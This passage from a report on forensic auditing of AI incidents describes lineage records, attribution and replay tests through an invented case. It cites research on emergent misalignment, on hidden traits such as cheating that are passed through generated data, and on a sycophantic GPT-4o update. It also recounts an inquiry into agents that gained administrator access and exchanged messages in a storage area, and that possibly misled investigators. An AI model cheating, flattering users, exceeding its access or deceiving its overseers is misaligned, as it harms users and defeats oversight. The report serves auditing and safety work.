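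Accuracy is harder to establish, because the best test is to retrain the model. The LoRIF paper reports this test only for GPT-2 small, a far smaller model, which was trained on many different subsets of its data. The outputs had a correlation of 0.34 with the method's predictions, where 1 would be perfect. An older and much slower method reached 0.39. In another test, on 1,024 examples, 50 were removed one at a time and the model was retrained with 50 different random seeds. The method's scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with the measured effects.

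For the 70-billion-parameter model, the researchers could only train for one more step on the top-ranked examples and check whether the reply became more likely. Its probability rose by 0.39%, about twice the rise with an older method. An AI judge gave the top-ranked example an average relevance score of 2.9 out of 5. These results are for fine-tuning data, and the researchers haven't tested the method on the far larger pretraining data.

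Sindlinger and colleagues tested attribution on a problem closer to an investigator's. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For the cases that only the fully trained model got right, they checked whether influence functions ranked the left-out sentences highly. For one pattern, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences were the right kind. For facts, the best figure was 35%. For a question about the capital of France, many of the top sentences mentioned only Paris or only France. The researchers also cite earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

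While preparing the test, they found that removing the sentences that linked the two halves of a fact lowered the models' accuracy on the facts their data had supported from about 20% by less than 4 percentage points. The models had learned most of the facts they knew from something other than those sentences. An investigator may therefore expect to find the document from which B1 learned a piece of bad advice when no such document exists.

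Chance is another source of error, because repeating a run gives different weights. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore propose predicting how a dataset changes the range of likely results. This suits a developer choosing data for the next run, but an investigator needs to know about the one run that produced B2. The order of the data may also matter. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) cites work in which the earliest and latest data had an outsized effect on the finished model.

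An auditor can therefore use attribution scores to decide which documents to read first, but the scores are too weak to record as measures of how much the model derives from each document. The auditor should record the scoring as its own activity, with the method and its settings, and the ranked list as the entity it generated. For a small fine-tune, the auditor can then test the list by repeating the training several times without the top-ranked documents.

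### The fallback relation

PROV has a vaguer relation, `wasInfluencedBy`, which covers any effect of one thing on another. More specific relations, such as derivation, use and attribution, are kinds of influence. `wasInfluencedBy` suits a link that somebody has good reason to believe in but can't classify. For example, a test of outputs might show that B2 resembles another company's model, X3, much more than it should, when nobody knows whether Birch merged in X3's weights or trained on its replies.

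```
wasInfluencedBy(ex:B2, ex:X3, [ ex:basis="audit:descent-test-2" ])
```

This is more honest than guessing at a derivation, but it doesn't record the size of the influence either, and it gives a validator little to check. It is a poor substitute for derivation lines to training data. All 40,000 examples influenced B1, so replacing those lines would make the record vaguer without adding information. A lazy or evasive company could also use it everywhere to avoid describing what it did, so an auditor should follow up on every such line in a company's own record.

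### Narrow training with broad effects

If the links don't record how large an effect each input had, a reader relies on common sense and assumes that a small or harmless-looking input had a small effect. Two findings from 2025 show that this assumption can be badly wrong.

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. When they then asked about other things, the model's responses included advice to users to electrocute themselves, suggestions of violence as a way to get money quickly and arguments for the extermination of humanity, according to the summary in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In Birch's graph, a file of code examples would be one `used` line among many, and somebody investigating harmful medical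 advice would probably skip it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and found that it had little to do with code. Training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance had a similar effect, while training on correct answers to the same questions had none. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice, and it is harder to spot when checking a dataset by eye. Further training on about 200 harmless examples removed the effect from the model trained on insecure code. An auditor could therefore overlook the small file that caused a fault or the small later fine-tune that hid or cured it.

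In later work, the effect looks less universal. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured how far each model's scores on eight kinds of misconduct moved from their original values towards the worst possible ones.

- The most affected model moved 56.5% of the way on average, and the least affected 0.1%. Size didn't explain the difference.
- On the eight questions from the original study, the models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers at all. A broader set of questions still showed more discrimination.
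- Part of the damage in the worst-affected model may have been a general loss of ability, and the least affected one has an unusual design that the training may barely have reached.

The team ran each combination only once and relied on AI judges, so the exact ranking of the models is uncertain.

The effect is also partly predictable. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activations before fine-tuning to measure how far test questions were from the training data. The closer a question was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 settings. Rewriting the same training content in another format, such as turning advice into code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

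This gives Birch practical reasons to keep more than hashes. With the starting weights and the full text of a fine-tuning file, an auditor could estimate which customers' questions the training most likely affected, and test those first. A description such as "6,000 coding examples" isn't enough, because the effects of training also depend on the examples' format and the starting model.

### Traits hidden in generated data

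Researchers call the other finding subliminal learning. Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes this design and reports that the preference passed between models with the same base but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

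Dubiński and colleagues then tried it with less benign traits. They steered a teacher to cheat in a chess game that it could win only by tampering with the board, and had it write number sequences. Students trained on the numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without that training. Another teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, which had seen neither names nor French in training, did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. The students always showed the traits less strongly than their teachers, and some transfers required training on the teacher's probabilities for each word rather than on its finished text.

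Researchers disagree about whether the two models must share their original weights for transfer to occur. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer between small models that did not share original weights, though it was usually slight. The study counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did, and measured how much stronger the preference was than in a matched control.

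| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Original weights, but not the order of the data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the data, but not the original weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Most of these tests used models with 160 million weights, and the strongest transfers between different models often came after so much training that the students' general language ability suffered. Still, the results suggest that the danger is greatest when a company trains a model on text from a closely related model. Birch would be doing this if it used B2's replies to train another descendant of B0.

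Reading the data wouldn't reveal the problem. When Tang and colleagues replaced every sequence with random draws that kept only the frequencies of the numbers, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in some of their models. This is why the record includes a derivation line directly from a student to its teacher.

That link has to lead to more than the teacher's weights, because in the owl experiment the preference came from the teacher's system prompt. If Birch had used its live service to write training examples on the afternoon of 14 June, the teacher would have been C18, with the faulty prompt P8. A derivation from B2 alone would omit that prompt, the most likely source of any problem. The record should also include the filter that removed examples, although passing the filter is only weak evidence that an example is harmless.

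An auditor may be able to find such a trait without the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports identifying hidden traits from the student's adapter by comparing it with directions that represent particular words in the base model. Birch should therefore keep each adapter as a separate file, even after merging it into the main weights.

### Behaviour that changes while the weights stay fixed

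In the opposite case, which is probably more common, the weights stay the same for months and every hash matches, but the assistant behaves differently because the information it looks up has changed. Suppose Birch gives Birch Assistant a library of health leaflets and a memory of each customer's earlier conversations. Staff edit the leaflets daily, and the memory changes with every conversation. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to take a snapshot of such a library.

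Birch can record the documents with the reply instead of creating a new service configuration each time a leaflet is edited. That many configurations would be as unmanageable as an entity for every optimiser step.

```
used(ex:answer-90117, ex:C24, 2026-11-03T11:05:02Z)
used(ex:answer-90117, ex:leaflet-6-v3, -, [ prov:role="retrieved document" ])
used(ex:answer-90117, ex:memory-5521-v14, -, [ prov:role="customer memory" ])
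```

At ten documents per reply and 32 bytes per hash, the hashes for a million replies a day take up 117 gigabytes a year. Birch must also keep the old versions of the leaflets, which are small compared with model weights.

PROV suits document retrieval much better than training, because the documents are separate things with clear versions. An investigator can also test a link by asking the same question many times with and without the leaflet. Nobody can remove a single training example from B2 in that way. However, the `used` lines list only what the search returned, and the reply may have gone wrong because of something the search missed. If an editor had deleted the leaflet containing the right warning, no `used` line would mention it. Only a dated history of the whole library and its search index would show what was missing.

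### The comparison with version control

A sceptic might say that it is unreasonable to expect all this of PROV. Programmers depend on version control systems such as Git, which have similar limits. These systems record who changed a line of code and when, but not how much the line matters, even though one wrong character can stop a program from running.

The comparison works well for finding when a fault appeared. Suppose somebody notices after 90 days that Birch Live recommends dangerous doses. Birch has 432 frozen versions. It can test the middle one, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat, so nine rounds are enough to find the first faulty version. Programmers search their code's history in the same way. The method works only if Birch kept the weights and the fault persisted once it appeared. It also takes more effort than with code, because a model gives bad advice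 only some of the time. Distinguishing a 0.1% rate of bad advice from a 0.3% rate takes roughly 8,000 replies from each version tested.

The comparison with software fails once the faulty change has been found. A programmer can read that change and often remove it while keeping everything written since. Birch would have two model files that differ in nearly all of their 8 billion weights. It could return to the earlier version, but it would lose whatever the model had learned afterwards. Training again without the suspect feedback would produce a third model with faults of its own.

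Birch can read the feedback that went into the model between the two versions, so the interval between frozen versions determines how much an investigator has to search. If customers leave 200,000 reactions a day, saving a version every five hours narrows the search to about 42,000 reactions, compared with 1.4 million if versions are saved weekly.

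## Working back from an incident to its causes

Suppose a regulator takes up the customer's complaint on 22 June. Its auditor starts with one harmful reply and has to work back through everything that produced it. The details of the audit below, like the rest of the case, are invented.

### Saving the evidence

Eight days after the incident, anything in the servers' memory is gone, so the auditor starts with whatever will disappear next. Suppose Birch deletes the full text of conversations after 30 days. The harmful exchange would then disappear on 14 July, along with any text Birch's software had added to the model's input. The auditor therefore first asks Birch to stop all scheduled deletions, including those of old weights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also advise outsiders to ask for disclosure early, because later updates make the original behaviour harder to reproduce.

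The auditor then asks for copies of the exchange, the log of replies for 14 June, the parts of the service configuration, the PROV files, and the weights of B1, B2 and the reward model R1. The auditor computes the hash of each copy on receipt and notes who handed it over and when. This history of who has held the evidence is its chain of custody, which a court may want to see. It can also be recorded in PROV, with each handover as an activity.

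### Finding the configuration and checking the record

The customer's screenshot shows only the time, which may not identify the configuration. The auditor therefore searches the log for the hash of the exchange and finds `ex:reply-88213`, whose record leads to C18. If the customer kept a signed receipt, the auditor checks that it contains the same manifest hash.

Before relying on the rest of the graph, the auditor checks the signatures, runs the PROV files through a validator and asks for proof that the current log continues the one Cedar saved on 3 June. The auditor also looks for gaps in the numbering of training runs. The signed root from the night of 14 June protects the entry for C18 from any later edit.

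### Tracing backwards

Song and colleagues describe how an analyst traces a computer intrusion by picking one version of a suspicious item, then following every path that leads to it and every path that leads away from it. The same procedure works here. The backward query lists every part of C18, whatever produced each part, whatever went into producing it, and so on, as far back as the record goes.

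SPARQL is W3C's query language for graphs stored as RDF. After the lines that declare the prefixes, the query would be:

```
SELECT DISTINCT ?source
WHERE {
  ex:C18 prov:hadMember ?part .
  ?part (prov:wasGeneratedBy | prov:used | prov:wasDerivedFrom)* ?source .
}
```

Names that begin with a question mark are blanks for the program to fill in. The vertical bars mean "or", and the star means that the program may follow these links zero or more times. The results include P8 and the earlier prompt P7, B2 and the run that produced it, R1, the practice questions, B1, the March data and B0.

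The query starts from the parts of C18 because C18 is recorded as a revision of C17. If the auditor started at C18 and followed derivations, the program would go back through every earlier configuration and list filters Birch had retired long before. To continue into Alder's record, the auditor would add `prov:alternateOf` to the list of links and run the query on the joined bundle. The program returns the items but not the routes between them, so the auditor needs another query to see, for instance, how the practice questions reached B2.

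Souza and colleagues describe a similar query that goes back from an AI agent's faulty decision "to find the cause", but this overstates what the query can do. It finds everything that could have contributed according to the record, most of which probably did no harm. The practice questions and the question filter appear in the results in the same way, whether or not either affected the reply.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *OOM-RL II*, set out four kinds of claim, each of which needs more evidence than the one before. Applied to Birch, they are:

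1. A customer received harmful advice.
2. The assistant gave such advice more often than it used to, on a stated set of questions.
3. The increase is associated with a particular part, such as the prompt.
4. That part caused the increase.

The third claim requires lineage, but the fourth requires an experiment or a good substitute for one. Liu and Chen reached this view after failing to explain a run of poor results in their own share-trading system. AI agents had written most of the software changes under human direction, and nobody had recorded which version produced each recommendation. A year of trading results and engineering notes didn't reveal a single technical cause.

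Their notes also record that in June 2026, a language model reviewing the system proposed changing the date on which training data ended. The software ignored that setting in the mode the system was using and calculated the date another way. The team skipped the proposal, but if they had adopted it, a lineage graph would have shown a suspicious change that had no effect.

### Listing the changes

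The auditor's next query lists, in order, Birch Assistant's configurations since it last behaved well and the parts that differ from one to the next. Engineers already work much like this. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a study of current practice, found that teams treat changes to code, settings and data formats around the time of a fault as possible causes.

Teams usually have records of how a deployed model was changed, but keep them apart from the monitoring that alerts them to incidents. A configuration identifier on every reply links the two.

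Deciding how far back to look is harder. Only the prompt has changed since Birch's satisfactory test of B2 with P7 on 8 June, but that test covered only that combination. A new prompt may expose a weakness in weights that behaved well under the old one, so the auditor goes back one more version, to B1, which passed its tests in March. If the hashes of the filters, settings, routing and serving code are the same throughout, the new weights and the new prompt remain as possible causes.

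### Replaying the suspects

The auditor builds all four combinations of weights and prompt, including B1 with P8, which never ran in the service. The auditor then gives each combination the customer's message and the earlier conversation 200 times, with a different random seed each time. A doctor reads the 800 replies in random order, without knowing which combination produced them, and marks the harmful ones. At one reply a minute, the reading takes about 13 hours.

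| | Old prompt, P7 | New prompt, P8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Old weights, B1** | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| **New weights, B2** | 3 of 200 (1.5%) | 38 of 200 (19%) |

Neither change explains the harm by itself. The new weights alone produced two more harmful replies than the old combination, and the new prompt alone produced one more. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. If the two effects added up, the new weights and prompt together would have produced about four harmful replies. They produced 38 in 200 runs, so the true rate for this message is probably between 14% and 25%.

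An auditor who changed one thing at a time could have reached any of three wrong conclusions. Each change looks harmless when made alone to the old combination. In the new combination, restoring P7 removes nearly all the harm, which makes the prompt look like the whole cause, but restoring B1 does too, which makes the weights look like the whole cause. Birch restored P7 on the day, and its engineers could easily have stopped investigating there, leaving a weakness in B2 that another prompt could expose.

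For the same reason, nobody can divide the blame into percentages. Restoring P7 prevents 35 of the 38 harmful replies, and restoring B1 prevents 36. These add up to 71, far more than the 38 harmful replies.

The replay also tests the record. If the recorded parts of C18 had produced only three harmful replies, the auditor would have had reason to suspect that something unrecorded was also running, such as an adapter. But the result applies to only one message, so the auditor should repeat the test with other medical questions. The result also can't prove that the old combination would have given this customer good advice, because that combination gave a harmful reply once in 200 runs.

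The auditor then examines each change. The prompt is easy to test because the auditor can restore one old line at a time. Suppose P7 included a line telling the assistant to refer medical questions to a doctor, P8 omitted it, and restoring it brings the rate back to 1.5%. For the weights, the auditor can check whether R1 gave high scores to confident but wrong medical advice, and use training-data attribution to decide which examples to read first. To confirm that R1 was responsible, the auditor would have to repeat the preference training with a different reward model, and the original run took 129 hours.

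Each additional suspect doubles the size of a full replay, so if all seven parts of the configuration had changed, it would take 128 combinations and 25,600 replies. *Debugging Machine Learning Pipelines* (Lourenço, Freire and Shasha, 2020) proposes using the record of earlier runs to choose which new ones to try. *BugDoc* (2020) applies the same idea to find a minimal cause, which here would be the pair of B2 and P8. Its example is a forecasting system that went wrong after an outside supplier switched a data feed from monthly to weekly figures. Faults that appear in only some replies require many runs of each combination.

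### Tracing forwards

The forward query lists everything that contains P8 or B2, everything made from them, and so on. In SPARQL, a caret before a relation makes the program follow it in the opposite direction.

Since the harm came from combining B2 with P8, the auditor should first examine other services that use both. A Birch product that uses P8 with B1 is less urgent, because that pair gave only two harmful replies. Cedar's service is harder to judge because it runs B2 with an adapter and its own prompt, which may also lack an instruction to refer people to a doctor. The auditor can find Cedar's service from the graph but has to test it to learn whether it is affected.

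The search should also cover affected customers. C18 produced about 333,000 replies in its eight hours, assuming a million replies a day spread evenly. If one in a thousand answered a similar question, about 330 customers were at risk, and about 63 of them, or 19%, received harmful advice. Conversations that continued after 18:00 also need checking.

### When part of the record is missing

Liu and Chen offer a useful test for incomplete records. They consider a claim settled only if it is true in every history that fits the surviving evidence, or false in every one. Their example is a recommendation that either of two versions of a program could have produced. Finding the missing log entry would show which version produced it, but not whether the other version would have avoided the loss.

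If Birch had deleted B1, the auditor could fill only the bottom row of the table. The auditor could conclude that the new prompt raised the rate from 1.5% to 19% with the new weights, but couldn't tell whether the old weights would have been safe with P8. The auditor could repeat the March fine-tune from B0, which took 57.5 hours, but the resulting model would be very similar to B1, not identical, and the auditor should note this in the report. Testing B0 with P8 would also help a little. If B0 seldom gave harmful advice, something in Birch's training probably mattered, though the auditor couldn't tell from this test which stage.

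If Birch hadn't logged the prompt edit, its record would show B2 with P7 at 15:20. Replaying that combination would give three harmful replies in 200, so the customer might have been unlucky or something unrecorded might have been running. One harmful reply isn't enough to tell which. But suppose the conversation log contains 30 similar questions from that afternoon, six of which received harmful answers. At the replay's rate of 1.5%, six or more would occur about once in 200,000 such afternoons. The auditor could then conclude that the record was wrong and look for the missing change in the saved model inputs or the prompt file's history.

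**If only outputs were available,** the auditor would have the customer's copy of the reply and could question the assistant as it runs in July. By then it has B2 with P7, so it would seldom give such advice. The auditor could report that a customer appears to have received harmful advice and that the present service rarely gives it, but not what had changed or who changed it. If the auditor also had a signed receipt from June, and its manifest hash differed from the one on a new receipt, the auditor would at least know that July's service was not the one that gave the advice.

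### Grading the findings

Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade findings by access, but the developer, who has the most access, may also have the strongest reason to prefer one answer. It is safer to grade each finding by whether the links it depends on have been tested or only asserted.

Wang and colleagues distinguish how a record was produced from how well it is protected against changes. An auditor should consider both, because an engineer's note can be wrong even if it is kept in a witnessed log, and an accurate automatic entry is easy to alter if it is kept in an ordinary file.

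| Finding | Evidence | Links | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| C18 produced the reply | Birch's log, a receipt from the time, and the signed root of that night | Asserted, but fixed before the complaint | Fairly strong |
| C18 had no unlisted parts | Birch's manifest; the replay reproduces the harm | Asserted, with partial support from a test | Moderate |
| B2 came from B1 through the recorded run | 29 of 1,000 blocks recomputed without a failure | Tested by sampling | Strong against widespread cheating, weak against a small edit |
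| The new weights and prompt together raised the rate of harm | The replay of four combinations | Tested | Strong for this message |
| R1 taught B2 to give overconfident advice | R1's scores and the record of the run | Partly tested | Moderate |
| No other Birch product used P8 | Birch's list of products | Asserted | Weak |

A finding that depends on a chain of links is no more reliable than the least reliable link. Agreement among Birch's own records is weaker evidence than it seems, because one false entry or faulty program could have affected them all. One matching entry from the company that hosts Birch's servers may be better evidence than ten from Birch.

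The report should list every important gap and state who should have had the missing record, whether the auditor asked for it, what answer came back, and which findings might change if the record turned up. It should say "Birch listed no other product with P8, and nobody has checked its servers" rather than "No other product used P8", which goes beyond the evidence, so that the next investigator knows what to check. The report should also distinguish a claim that nobody has established from one that the surviving evidence can't settle because two known histories both fit.

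### OpenAI's inquiry into GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an explanation similar to the finding about B2 and P8. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

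One of the changes added a reward based on customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It was less sure about the effect of memory, which made sycophancy worse in some cases but had not been shown to do so in general.

This is an asserted finding from the party with the best access, and OpenAI worded it cautiously. In its account, published a week after the release, OpenAI reported no replay to separate the effects of the changes. Such a test takes far more work for training changes than for a prompt change. Three changes give eight possible models, and OpenAI would already have had only the one with none of the changes and the one with all of them, so it would have had to train the other six. Returning to the earlier model removed every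 change at once, so the recovery couldn't show which of them had mattered.

The tests before release also show why a last good result can mislead. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of customers who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. An auditor who took those results as evidence of good behaviour would have relied on tests that couldn't detect the fault.

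An auditor could not reliably tell from the date alone which model and system prompt produced a given reply that week. OpenAI released the new model from 24 to 25 April. It edited the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm, then began restoring the old model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. During those 24 hours, two customers writing at the same time could have received replies from different model weights.

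### METR's inquiry into OpenAI's agents

After the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI let outsiders examine some of its records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts of AI agents' actions and reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a storage area the agents had used to exchange messages. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

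The investigators couldn't replay the incident on the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each dataset. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed some details of the main model's training from the published report.

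Because of these limits, METR couldn't trace the behaviour back to a training run or dataset, or establish whether it belonged to a wider pattern, though it could reconstruct the sequence of events in detail. In PROV's terms, METR had a good record of what the agents did but almost no lineage for the model.

The inquiry contains examples of both kinds of link. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. The investigators saw no sign of redaction, but they had only OpenAI's word that none had taken place. They tested completeness themselves by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. METR couldn't rule out that the entries had been altered, because OpenAI had copied them on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system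 that held them.

The first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion. A later search for any contact with the message store found 1,196 transcripts, and the investigators substantially revised their report. An auditor should therefore ask how a company chose the records it handed over, since even an honest search can distort the findings if it is too narrow.

There was so much text that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read it, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. All the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled the investigators.

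### Whether lineage records help investigators

No published study seems to measure whether lineage records make investigations faster or more accurate. Lourenço and colleagues compared the efficiency and accuracy of their debugging method with those of other automatic methods, but not with those of people working without the records. Liu and Chen propose a way to link each recommendation to the software that made it, but they haven't shown that it improves diagnosis.

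The closest recent evidence concerns AI agents that search for faults in databases. For *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) built 83 working environments with provenance graphs and planted 21 kinds of fault, such as an exchange rate that was a day out of date. The agents could inspect tables and logs and trace lineage. Seven commercial models found the right cause 48% of the time on average. In about 18% of those correct answers, the agent had examined less than half of the evidence that led to the cause. The scoring accepts only one route to each cause, so some of these answers may have had good support that was not counted.

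These results show that access to a lineage graph doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis, and that an auditor should check what an AI agent examined as well as its answer. They don't show how much the graph helped, because every agent had one. A direct test would give some investigators the lineage graph and others only ordinary logs, then compare their speed and accuracy on the same planted faults. It should include faults like Birch's that occur only when two changes combine, since a list of suspected changes is most likely to mislead people who expect a single cause.
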